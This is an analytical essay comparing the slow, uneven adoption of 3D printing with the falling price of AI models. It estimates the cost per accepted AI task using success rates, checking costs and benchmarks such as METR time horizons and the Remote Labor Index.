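| Printers run 80% of the time | about 131 |
| Printers run 80% of the time and cost 40% less | about 114 |
| Printers work twice as fast, with no other change | about 103 |
| Researchers' best case: all of these, plus cheaper powder and dies 30% lighter | 60 |

In the best case, printing would be clearly cheaper than milling, but the conditions for that case are hard to meet. The researchers' own laboratory could keep its printer running for at most 77% of the time. The comparison also assumes that everything about printing improves while the cost of milling stays the same.

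Estimates of the market suited to printing depend heavily on whether they count designs or pieces. A manufacturer might have 1,000 part designs and make 900 of them in runs of 100 and the other 100 in runs of 100,000. The low-volume designs would be 90% of its catalogue but less than 1% of the pieces it makes. If a fifth of those low-volume designs suited printing, they would account for 18% of all its designs but only about 0.2% of its pieces. A survey of designs could therefore suggest a large market even if printing would produce very few of the finished goods.

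GE's search for castings to replace with printed parts provides a rare real figure for the share worth converting. Its engineers reviewed hundreds of castings and found 180 that might be cheaper to print. Further analysis cut the list to nine, or 5% of the candidates, and GE converted four. More parts may have been suitable, since the team had limited time and considered only parts that fitted one model of printer. But small castings in expensive alloys, like GE's, suit printing unusually well, so the share would probably be lower in most other factories.

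Official statistics generally record what factories sell, not how many copies of each part they make, so any estimate for manufacturing as a whole is rough. One starting point is McKinsey's estimate of a $770 billion market for low-volume parts such as implants and tools. If 5% of that market suited printing, as in GE's shortlist, the printable share would be worth about $39 billion at the prices of existing processes. At 30%, the lowest share McKinsey assumed, it would be worth $231 billion. Those amounts equal roughly 0.2% and 1.4% of the value added by the world's manufacturers.

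Something like 0.2–1.4% of manufacturing by value might therefore suit printing at recent costs. The share of parts by number would be much lower, probably well below 1%, because low-volume parts tend to be expensive and factories make cheap ones by the million. The upper estimate by value is about ten times the industry's 2025 revenue on the Wohlers count, which would leave room for many years of growth, but the lower estimate is less than twice that revenue.

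Both figures could be wrong by a wide margin. The $770 billion was a forecast, and a shortlist from one engine maker is weak evidence about implants or tools. The range leaves out consumer goods, where each tenth of a percent of McKinsey's $4 trillion market would add $4 billion. It also excludes products that nobody makes yet because no established process can. Cheaper printing would raise the total, and cheaper moulds or faster milling would lower it.

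## Where falling costs did bring rapid adoption

For a few products, 3D printing replaced the established process almost completely. The best-documented case is the custom hearing aid, which has a plastic shell made to fit one person's ear canal. Manufacturers switched to printing these shells in the 2000s, before the boom in home printers.

### Hearing-aid shells

Technicians used to make each hearing-aid shell by hand, which was slow and required precision. An error of a fraction of a millimetre could cause severe discomfort, according to *How Will 3D Printing Impact Sonova?*, a Harvard student paper about the market leader.

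Moulding was too expensive to compete because every shell is different and would need its own mould. A printer can make dozens of different shells in one build for about the same cost as dozens of identical ones. Printing instead competed with handwork, which gets only slightly cheaper as volume rises.

*Is 3D Printing a Threat to Global Trade?* (Freund, Mulabdic and Ruta, 2019) reports that 3D printing cut hearing-aid production from nine steps to three: scanning, modelling and printing. At the Danish maker Widex, half as many workers did four times as much work, according to disruptiveinnovation.se's *3D Printing of Hearing Aids at Widex, Denmark*. Labour per shell therefore fell by seven eighths, and the shells were better.

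The price of the printer mattered much less. Freund and colleagues put it at around $150,000. If one printer made 50 shells a day, 250 days a year, for five years, its purchase price would add $2.40 to the cost of each shell. Halving that price would save $1.20 on a hearing aid that typically cost the user more than $2,300.

### What had to exist before the switch

Companies were trying to print hearing-aid shells by the late 1980s. GN ReSound, one of the large makers, explored the technology in 2002 and was printing 90% of its production by 2008. The adoption time of fewer than 500 days that Freund and colleagues give for hearing-aid makers covers only the last stage of this process.

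The missing technology for printing hearing-aid shells arrived in stages between 2000 and 2005. Materialise began working on design software with the Swiss maker Phonak in 2000. In 2001 two Danish graduate students built a prototype scanner for the shells, and Widex immediately signed an agreement to develop it. In 2002 a German firm launched a suitable resin that was safe to wear in the ear. In 2005 the printer maker EnvisionTEC sold Phonak a machine that, after some trial and error, made shells similar in colour and material to the old ones. Widex and its competitors had earlier tried and abandoned fusing powder with a laser.

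*The non-disruptive emergence of an Ecosystem for 3D Printing* (Sandström, 2016) follows the industry from 1989 to 2008. Every firm needed new skills and ran into operational problems, and early adopters also had to choose a printer before anyone knew which kind would work best. Even in printing's most favourable market, about 15 years passed between the first attempts and general use.

The same hearing-aid companies continued to lead the market. Sandström found that printing had little effect on competition, and Freund and colleagues report that six firms had held about 99% of the world market for 15 years. They also cite an observer who said that no company that kept to the old methods survived. These claims can both be true because the large makers all switched to printing. It replaced one step in their work, and they kept their electronics, sales networks and technicians' skill at fitting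 components into a shell.

### Trade in hearing aids

Many forecasters expected printing to make manufacturing local, since a clinic could print what it used to import. One study from the bank ING suggested that printing could eliminate as much as 40% of world trade by 2040. Freund and colleagues tested the idea on hearing aids by comparing their exports with those of similar products before and after 2007, when printing became widespread. Their basic equation is

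ln X = γ + δ + βD + ε

where X is a country's exports of a product in a given year, γ captures lasting differences between countries and products, δ captures whatever happened to that country's exports in general that year, and ε is the error. D equals 1 for hearing aids from 2007 onwards and 0 otherwise, so β measures how far hearing aids pulled away from the other products.

The estimated β was positive, meaning that exports rose; it would have been negative if production had moved close to customers. One version of the estimate implies a rise of 78%, and the 2019 paper's headline figure is 58% over nearly a decade. In a later journal article under the same title, Freund, Mulabdic and Ruta (2022) used differences in when producers adopted printing and estimated a rise of roughly 80%. Hearing aids are light and cheap to ship, and making them in volume takes specialised equipment and staff,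 so firms had little reason to spread production out. For 35 other partly printed products, the 2019 paper found that the effect was smaller for heavier products and might reverse for bulky ones.

The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. Trade statistics put all hearing aids under one code, including models that sit behind the ear in a standard moulded case. Those models became much more popular in the same decade, for reasons that had little to do with printed shells, and the 2019 comparison would attribute any resulting growth in trade to printing. The paper's claim that nearly 100% of all hearing aids are printed likewise fits only custom models. *How 3D Printing May Increase Trade in Hearing Aids* (Taylor and Downing, 2021) gives a figure of 98% for one American maker, Starkey.

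### Clear aligners

A clear aligner is a thin plastic tray that pushes teeth slightly towards a new position. The patient wears a series of them, each a little different from the last. *Advancements in Clear Aligner Fabrication* traces the idea to the orthodontist Harold Kesling in 1945, but making a new shape by hand for every small movement was too much work for most treatments. Align Technology, founded in 1997, used software to plan all the stages and launched its Invisalign system in 1999. The company had made a million unique aligners by 2001, according to its own *The company behind the smile*.

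Align Technology prints a mould of the patient's teeth for each stage of treatment and presses a plastic sheet over it to make the aligner, according to its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*). The aligner itself usually isn't printed. Printing made moulds cheap enough to use each one for a single aligner. By the end of 2025 the company had made over 2.4 billion aligners for about 22 million patients, or roughly 109 per patient (Align Technology, 2026).

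Dentists originally had to take a physical impression of a patient's teeth and post it to Align, but more than 95% of orders now arrive as digital scans. Dentists also needed training, and *Case Studies*, by the Align investor Kleiner Perkins, says orthodontists fought the system at first because it changed how they practised.

There were no old aligner factories to convert, so almost all aligners were made with printing from the start. Aligners have been slower to replace braces. Align estimates that its system could treat almost all of the 22 million people who start orthodontic treatment each year, but puts its share of cases started through orthodontists at about 10%. The share for all brands is higher. *Orthodontic Aligners* cites reports that aligners make up 30–45% of a practice's caseload, though this may not be true in poorer countries.

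Braces remain a strong competitor to aligners. *Influence of Water Storage on the Mechanical Properties of 3D-Printed Aligners* notes that braces often work better in complex cases. Align's volume grew only 4.7% in 2025, and its aligner revenue only 0.5%. Cheaper printing would probably do little to change this, because Align earns about $1,240 in aligner revenue per case and the patient also pays for the dentist's time. Align hopes to print aligners directly, without a mould. It bought a firm with the necessary technology in 2024, but has so far begun only limited production of certain appliances.

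### Desktop printers

The market for cheap printers has grown quickly since 2024. Shipments of machines under $2,500 were 47% higher in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, according to CONTEXT. CONTEXT's *Quarterly Global Industrial 3D Printer Shipments Surge* (2026) reports a further rise of 39% in the first quarter of 2026. Machines under $2,500 brought in 54% of all revenue from printer sales that quarter.

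Bambu Lab, a Shenzhen company, led the growth. Its rival Creality had the largest share of the budget printer market in early 2025, at 39%, but Bambu Lab overtook it and finished the year with 37%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bambu Lab overtakes Creality as the world's top-selling budget 3D printer brand*. *Uneven Growth in a Maturing Industry* (Masuch, 2026) reports that Bambu Lab forecasts revenue of more than €1 billion.

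Tom's Hardware noted that fear of American tariffs may have brought some purchases forward in early 2025. That fear cannot explain the following year's growth, which was measured against that unusually strong quarter.

Falling prices don't explain the latest surge very well either. In the first quarter of 2026, revenue from cheap printers rose 54% while shipments rose 39%, so average revenue per printer went up about 11%. The machines had become easier to use and could now print well in several colours, and many buyers were willing to pay a little more for that.

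In a guest article about the printers of 2016, Duncan Stewart, director of research at Deloitte Canada, complained that home machines jammed, broke down and made small plastic items of little use. He expected this to last for a decade or more. He was right that households would go on buying their goods from shops, but he underestimated how much the machines would improve. Hobbyists still use cheap printers, but CONTEXT attributes a growing part of demand to "print farms", businesses that run large numbers of desktop printers to make goods for sale.

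### Printed metal in phones, watches and weapons

Consumer electronics suggest that 3D printing can suit large batches as well as small ones. The cases of the Apple Watch Ultra 3 and the titanium Series 11 are printed, and CONTEXT reports strong demand in China for metal printers that make titanium phone frames and hinges for folding phones. Manufacturers make very large numbers of identical parts like these.

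The break-even formula can account for printed titanium parts, because machining them is expensive too. Factories normally cut these parts from solid blocks. Titanium is expensive and hard to cut, and most of the block is wasted when the part is a thin frame. Apple says printing its watch cases takes half as much raw titanium as its earlier method. If machining costs more per part than printing, printing is cheaper at any volume. Printing has no such advantage for a plastic phone case, which a moulding plant can make for cents.

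Defence has become the industry's largest source of revenue, according to *Wohlers Report 2026* (Voulpiotis, 2026). Armed forces print hard-to-obtain spare parts, and their suppliers print parts for missiles and drones. CONTEXT reports that a military drone maker has given the printer manufacturer EOS its largest contract ever, and that Western demand for laser metal printers may exceed supply. Shipments of those printers rose 24% in the first quarter of 2026. AM Research's count in *3D Printing Market Hits $16B in 2025 as Growth Picks Up Again* put metal printing of all kinds at $6.27 billion in 2025.

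Military buyers often care more about getting a part quickly, or from a domestic supplier, than about its price. Their orders are therefore good evidence that printing works in production, but weaker evidence that falling costs bring adoption. Those orders could also shrink if military budgets did.

### Were the old forecasts early or wrong?

Woodcock writes in *Industrial shipments rebound as entry-level surge continues* that cheap printers are "making good on promises made over a decade ago". This is fair for shipments, since Gartner's forecast for 2019 did come true, though about six years late.

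Pundits also made promises about how people would use the machines. Stewart recalls that in 2010 they proclaimed "a factory in every home". China exported about five million printers in 2025, and the world has more than two billion households. Even if every printer had gone to a different home, fewer than one household in 400 would have received one that year. Nothing in the recent growth suggests that a few more years would be enough for people to print as many consumer goods as McKinsey estimated.

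The prediction that printing would move from prototypes to finished products looks more accurate now than it did a decade ago. In the mid-2010s, Stewart found that final parts made up less than 10% of business use. In a 2026 survey by the German engineering association VDMA, described by Masuch, companies reported for the first time that series products were the largest share of the parts they printed. The two samples differ, so we cannot calculate a rate of change from them, but a shift toward finished products is consistent with the growth in printing services and metal machines.

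Forecasters who expected 3D printing to remake manufacturing within a decade or two were wrong about its scale as well as its timing. Any failed forecast can be defended as early if there is no limit on how late it can be. AMPOWER expects industrial printing to grow 14% a year for five years, from about €11 billion to about €22 billion. That would be a good result for the industry, but it would still be less than 0.2% of the value that the world's manufacturers add today.

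### Solar panels

Forecasts for solar panels, unlike those for 3D printing, were commonly too pessimistic. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020, all from the large economic models used to study climate policy. The projected declines averaged 2.6% a year and all were below 6%, while costs actually fell by about 15% a year.

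Over ten years, a fall of 2.6% a year cuts the cost by 23%, a fall of 6% a year cuts it by 46%, and a fall of 15% a year cuts it by 80%.

Simple trends have predicted the costs of energy technologies better than experts have. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) checked experts' forecasts for several technologies, and forecasts from experience curves and trends over time, against costs in 2019. The experts' ranges were much less likely to contain the true cost than the ranges from the statistical methods, though both approaches tended to underestimate progress.

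Adoption followed, with solar panels' share of the world's electricity rising from about 1% in 2015 to about 7% in 2024, according to the energy think tank Ember. Most of the obstacles that held back 3D printing don't apply to solar panels. Customers get the same electricity they would get from a coal plant, so they don't have to test it, redesign anything or learn a new skill. The grid that carries it already existed, although it eventually needs storage or backup as solar's share grows. Factories also make identical panels by the million, so cumulative production can double quickly.

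Germany and other countries also guaranteed high prices for solar electricity in the 2000s, long before it could compete unaided. Those subsidies paid for the early production that brought costs down. Solar power shows that technology can spread fast when it gets cheaper, but it also took decades of development and a public willingness to pay for it while it was expensive.

### How accurately trends predict cost

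Farmer and Lafond measured how reliable such forecasts are. For each of 53 technologies, they forecast costs from a past year onward, using only the data available by then, and compared the forecasts with actual costs. They modeled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it falls by a fixed amount each year and also shifts up or down by a random amount, and these random shifts persist.

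In the simplest version of the model, where each year's shock is independent of the others, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is about

K² (τ + τ²/m) × (m − 1)/(m − 3)

K is the estimated typical size of a yearly shock, and m is the number of past yearly changes. The τ term comes from future shocks. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the trend, an error that grows with each year of the forecast. The last fraction accounts for K being an estimate.

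If a technology's log cost has fallen by 0.10 a year, or about 9.5%, with yearly shocks of 0.15, the central forecast is that in ten years it will cost 37% of what it does now. With 30 years of data, an error of typical size would put the true figure at 21% or 65%. With only five years of data, it would be 12% or 118%, so the forecaster could not be confident that the cost would fall. People most want a forecast when a technology is new and its record is therefore short.

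The choice between the experience curve (Wright's law) and Moore's law matters less. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes Nagy and colleagues' finding that the experience curve forecasts best, with Moore's law close behind. Lafond and colleagues found that the two methods usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between them gives little extra reason to believe either.

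All these tests concern only cost. A forecaster in 2010 who perfectly predicted the price of home printers would still have needed another way to estimate how many goods people would print.

### Electric motors in factories

American factories took about four decades to switch to electric power, even though it was plainly useful. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. Electric motors still supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power around 1900, and did not supply half until about 1920 (Paul David, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, 1990).

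A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned shafts along the ceilings. Belts ran from the shafts down to each machine. Owners built factories with several floors to keep the shafts short, and they placed machines according to how much power each needed. When factories first adopted electricity, they replaced the steam engine with one large motor, or with several that each drove a group of machines. This saved some fuel but kept most of the shafts and belts, along with the layout they required.

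The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. A factory could then spread out on one floor under a lighter roof, with its machines arranged in the order of the work. It could also stop one machine for repair without stopping the others. But an owner needed a new building to get the full benefit, and the old one often had years of use left. New industries, which were building their first plants anyway, moved sooner. David links about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s to the spread of these motors.

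The delay in electrifying factories was partly due to cost. Electricity from utilities became much cheaper in real terms only after about 1914, and David treats this as one cause of the rapid change in the 1920s. The price of the motor alone was a poor guide to adoption because buyers also had to pay for power and a building. Cheap power made it worthwhile to rebuild factories, but the work took time.

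### What the fast cases had in common

| Case | Pace | Why users switched | What else they needed | Strength of the old method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing-aid shells | Under 500 days in the final stage, after about 15 years of trials | Far less labour and a better fit | Scanners, software and safe resin, all ready by 2005 | Weak: slow handwork |
| Titanium phone and watch parts | In mass production by 2025 | Less wasted metal | Fast metal printers and finishing | Weak: costly machining |
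| Solar panels | From 1% to 7% of world electricity in nine years, after decades of development | Cheap power, with early subsidies | A grid, which already existed | Mixed: old plants were paid for, but demand was growing |
| Desktop printers | Chinese exports up about ninefold from 2017 to 2025 | Better machines at low prices | Little for hobbyists, more for print farms | Strong for ordinary goods, weak for hobbies |
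| Clear aligners | About 10% of orthodontists' new cases after 26 years (Align only) | Less visible than braces | Planning software and trained dentists | Strong: braces work well |
| Electric motors in factories | About 40 years to reach half of factory power | Better layout and cheaper power | New buildings and cheap electricity | Strong: steam plants were paid for |

Adoption was fastest where users could replace one step without changing anything around it. Hearing-aid makers only had to change how they formed the shell, and power companies could connect solar panels to the grid they already had. Adoption was slower among factory owners, who had to rebuild, and orthodontists, who had to change how they treated patients.

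Weak competition from other manufacturing methods also helped a great deal. Printing beat handwork for shells and machining for titanium, but it has made little headway against moulds that turn out plastic parts for cents. Customisation weakens the competition by ruling out moulds, and an expensive material can have the same effect, as it did with the phone parts.

Cost matters in every row, but seldom the cost that forecasters found easiest to track. Hearing-aid makers saved on labour with a printer that cost $150,000. The falling cost of solar panels was close to the falling cost of the electricity they produce, because sunlight is free and a panel needs little labour once it is installed. An experience curve for equipment is most useful for forecasting adoption in such cases. The LEAP fuel nozzle, by contrast, needed years of testing that a cheaper printer would not have avoided, and its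 better performance justified that expense.

Six cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, and several conditions occur together. It is also easier to judge that a rival was "weak" once the outcome is known. A forecaster in 2000 could have seen that shells needed a lot of handwork, but would have had more trouble predicting when a suitable resin would appear.

### The danger of choosing a disappointment

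3D printing is a tempting comparison for a new technology because it disappointed. Suppose that 100 technologies become much cheaper and 40 of them spread quickly. A technology chosen at random would have a 40% chance of being one that spread quickly, but someone who picks a famous disappointment from the other 60 will always find slow adoption. We can therefore learn from the history of 3D printing how adoption gets held up, but not how often that happens.

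Choosing solar panels or computer chips as examples creates the opposite bias, making falling costs seem more likely to bring rapid adoption than they are. The databases behind experience-curve research are also likely to leave out products that failed early, because a technology usually has to survive for years before anyone compiles a long record of its costs.

A fairer sample would come from a list made before the outcomes were known. The McKinsey Global Institute's 2013 report, for example, named 12 technologies that might transform the economy by 2025, including 3D printing and renewable energy. An analyst who had picked renewable energy instead of 3D printing would now conclude that forecasters had been too cautious.

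## The price of AI and the cost of a finished task

AI has become cheaper much faster than 3D printers did. For a business, however, the price of an AI model, like the price of a printer, is only part of the cost of a finished piece of work. The total also depends on how often the model succeeds and how much it costs to check whether it has.

### How AI use is priced

Most AI tools for office work run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Individuals usually pay a monthly subscription, but companies that build AI into their own software pay by the token, and the tokens a model writes (output) cost more than those it reads (input). The AI company Anthropic's page for its most capable generally available model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists a price of $8 per million input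 tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those rates, summarising a 10,000-token document in 500 tokens costs 10 cents, of which 8 cents is for reading and 2 cents is for writing.

Token prices alone are a poor measure of progress because newer models can do more with each token. The research group Epoch AI instead measured the price of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 33% on a set of PhD-level science questions and cost $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024, a much smaller model, Phi 4, scored 53% and cost 12 cents per million.

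Epoch AI estimated that the price of matching GPT-4's performance on those questions fell by a factor of 40 each year. Across six benchmarks and a range of scores, the yearly factor varied from 9 to 900. The fastest declines came in the last year of the data, which ended in early 2025, and Epoch AI was less sure that they would persist. Even a ninefold fall cuts the price by 89% in one year, and the price of home 3D printers took four years to fall that far.

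Other estimates are lower. Inference costs fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, according to a gu-log blog post about newer Epoch AI work (*AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year*, 2026). *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found a very fast decline in the price of a given level of performance. It cites an earlier study in which the "cost of pass", the expected cost of one correct answer, fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23 on a harder one.

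Prices fall more slowly if we track a tier of models instead of a fixed level of performance. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models, or fell by about 47% and 36% a year. The models in each tier probably also improved, so buyers gained more than the lower prices alone.

The best models don't always get cheaper. Claude Fable 5 came out in 2026 at twice the price of Anthropic's previous flagship, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on deeplearning.ai. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models.

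### More tokens for harder work

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and customers usually pay for that text as output. Agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser, use even more tokens because they reread their earlier work at each step.

The cost of an attempt depends on how engineers build the agent as well as on the price of a token. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens to its record, half of them written by the model. If the agent rereads the whole record at every step, it processes about 10 million input tokens, and the job would cost about $85 at Fable 5.2's standard rates. Anthropic charges 20 cents per million tokens for "cache reads", which reuse text stored from earlier steps. If the agent reread all its old text at that price, the job would cost about $8, before any charge for storing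 the text.

Newer models can also use fewer tokens for the same work. According to gu-log, OpenAI's o4-mini solved about 27% of a set of university-level mathematics problems in April 2025, using 43 million output tokens. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 matched that score with 5 million.

Total use has nevertheless grown quickly, because people give AI more and harder work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent. In June 2026 the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many. Among individual users outside the company, the share who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

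At Du's rate of decline for economy models, token prices would have fallen by about 31% over those seven months, so a fiftyfold increase in tokens would have raised a researcher's bill about 35-fold. That figure is for spending per worker, not per task, and OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models. Direct figures for spending per task are scarce. The cost of a task of fixed difficulty has almost certainly fallen a great deal, but the average task people give AI has become much longer, so the average bill per task may well have risen.

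### Cost per accepted task

A business needs work of an acceptable standard, so the useful measure is the cost per accepted task: the full cost of getting one piece of work to that standard, including checking and redoing failures. Let a be the cost of one AI attempt, k the cost of checking it, h the cost of having a person do the task and p the chance that the attempt is good enough. If failures go back to the person, the expected cost is

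C = a + k + (1 − p)h

Suppose a person charges $200 for a task, an AI attempt costs $5 and checking it costs $40. If the person does the task whenever the AI fails, the expected cost at a success rate of 40% is 5 + 40 + 0.6 × 200, or $165. At 80% it is $85.

| Success rate | Attempt costs $5 | Attempt costs 50 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $205 | $200.50 |
| 40% | $165 | $160.50 |
| 80% | $85 | $80.50 |
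| 95% | $55 | $50.50 |

Cutting the model's price by 90% saves only $4.50 per task. At a 40% success rate, that is less than 3% of the total cost, whereas halving the printer's price cut the steel blower's cost by 13%. Raising the success rate by 2.25 percentage points would save as much as the 90% price cut.

Trying AI first is cheaper than giving every task straight to the person only if p is greater than (a + k)/h, which here is 22.5%. Even a free model would need to succeed more than 20% of the time to cover the cost of checking its work.

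The formula assumes that the checker catches every failure. If the checker misses a share m of the bad work, and each missed error costs the firm L, the expected cost rises by

(1 − p)m(L − h)

because the firm pays for the damage instead of for a person to redo the task. With 5% of failures missed and a loss of $2,000 each time, this adds $54 at a success rate of 40%. The total becomes $219, more than the person would have charged. At 80% it adds only $18.

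A person may be able to repair a flawed draft for less than $200, so not every failure is a complete loss. But fixing a confusing draft may take longer than starting again.

### When checking is cheap

Programmers can often check code by running tests, which compare what the code does with what it should do. In mathematics, software can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, so a person only has to confirm that the theorem is the intended one. If an automatic check cost $1 instead of $40, the task in the example would cost $126 at a success rate of 40%.

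Cheap checking also makes it practical to let the model try again, but repeated attempts help less than the average success rate suggests. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reports that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, its overall success rate would be 50%. Three attempts at each task would raise that to 62.5%, compared with 87.5% if every task had a 50% chance of success on each attempt.

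Work can also pass an automatic test and still be unacceptable. Code that passes its tests, for example, can be hard for colleagues to maintain. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole piece of work than when an algorithm scored it.

Checking is expensive when the checker has to repeat much of the work. A lawyer checking whether a memo missed a relevant case may have to redo the search. If checking cost $160 in the earlier example, the expected cost would be $205 even at an 80% success rate, so the firm would save nothing by using AI.

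Models also tend to improve faster at tasks whose results are easy to check. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is easier to use when software can test whether an attempt succeeded. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress on other kinds of work might not have accelerated as much.

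METR's recent tests of judgement support that caution. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, they are improving at this kind of work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR rated one recent model "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model had been clearly below the bar a year earlier.

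### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on complete freelance projects, such as designing a product, producing a video or analysing data. Most of its 240 projects came from freelancers who had already done the work. Each project has a written brief, the files needed to complete it and the freelancer's finished work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest cost more than $10,000.

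An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. It earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so the projects it completed were cheaper than average. Many failures were obvious. About 36% of the agents' submissions were incomplete, and 18% included corrupt or unusable files. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and simple data work.

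In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on a test built from real paid work. The previous version, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%. Scores rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about 13 months, which is very fast for a test of this kind, although most projects still fail.

The index leaves out some common kinds of freelance work, including projects that require teamwork or conversations with the client. It also makes checking look quicker than it would be in practice. Evaluations took 11.4 minutes on average, but evaluators could compare the AI's work with a good human version, which a client who hires an AI instead of a person would not have. Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluators to disagree more as the AI's work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. A client can reject an empty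 file in seconds but may need hours to find one wrong assumption in a polished financial model.

The same problem affects a measure that the researchers call "autoflation", the fall in the total cost of the projects when each is done by the cheapest method that works. For a project that AI fails, the measure counts the price of human work but not the cost of the failed attempt or of discovering that it failed, so a firm would save less than autoflation suggests.

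### Time horizons and success half the time

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon. Its researchers estimate how long skilled people take to complete each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software. They then run an AI agent on the same tasks and fit a curve for its chance of success:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where t is the time a person would need, β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

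The 50% time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since updated the measure with much longer tasks. According to Faisal, the update showed that recent models can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

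A business often needs more than a 50% chance of success, and the horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*. A curve through those two points gives about nine minutes at 90% and half a minute at 99%. The 99% figure is only a rough guide, because METR does not publish 99% horizons, which would take many more very short tasks to measure accurately.

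Whether a 50% success rate is useful depends on how well a firm can tell good work from bad. In the $200 example, a firm that gave every task to the AI would pay $145 per task on average. Suppose that, as with GPT-5, the AI always fails at a third of the tasks, always succeeds at another third and sometimes succeeds at the rest. If the firm learned to recognise the tasks that always fail and gave them straight to a person, its average cost would drop to $130. If it also learned which tasks always succeed and stopped checking them, the cost would fall to about $117. Firms can therefore save money by learning where a model is reliable, even if the model doesn't change.

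The exact horizons are uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Doublings may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

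A more serious problem for businesses is that METR's tasks are more self-contained than most jobs and have clearer criteria for success. The people timed on them also had little prior knowledge of the projects. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the horizons as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

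Success rates on real work are still rising. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. The estimated rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. If attempts and checks cost the same share of a person's fee as in the $200 example, the longer tasks were not worth giving to AI in March but were by October. Success also varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

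Results were less encouraging in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

### Better and cheaper at the same time

The main difference from 3D printing is that AI's success rate is rising quickly while its price falls, so less money is lost to failures too. When Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, it cut the token price by 20%, and the score on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled. In the $200 example, if an attempt costs $5 on the old model and $4 on the new one, the cost per accepted task would fall from about $209 to $161 at those scores. About $47 of that saving comes from redoing fewer failed tasks, and only $1 comes from the lower price. The higher success rate therefore turns a small loss from using AI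 into a clear gain.

Newer models can also save time. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6% of a set of computer tasks in simulations at about 40 minutes each, while its predecessor completed 65.7% at about 75 minutes each.

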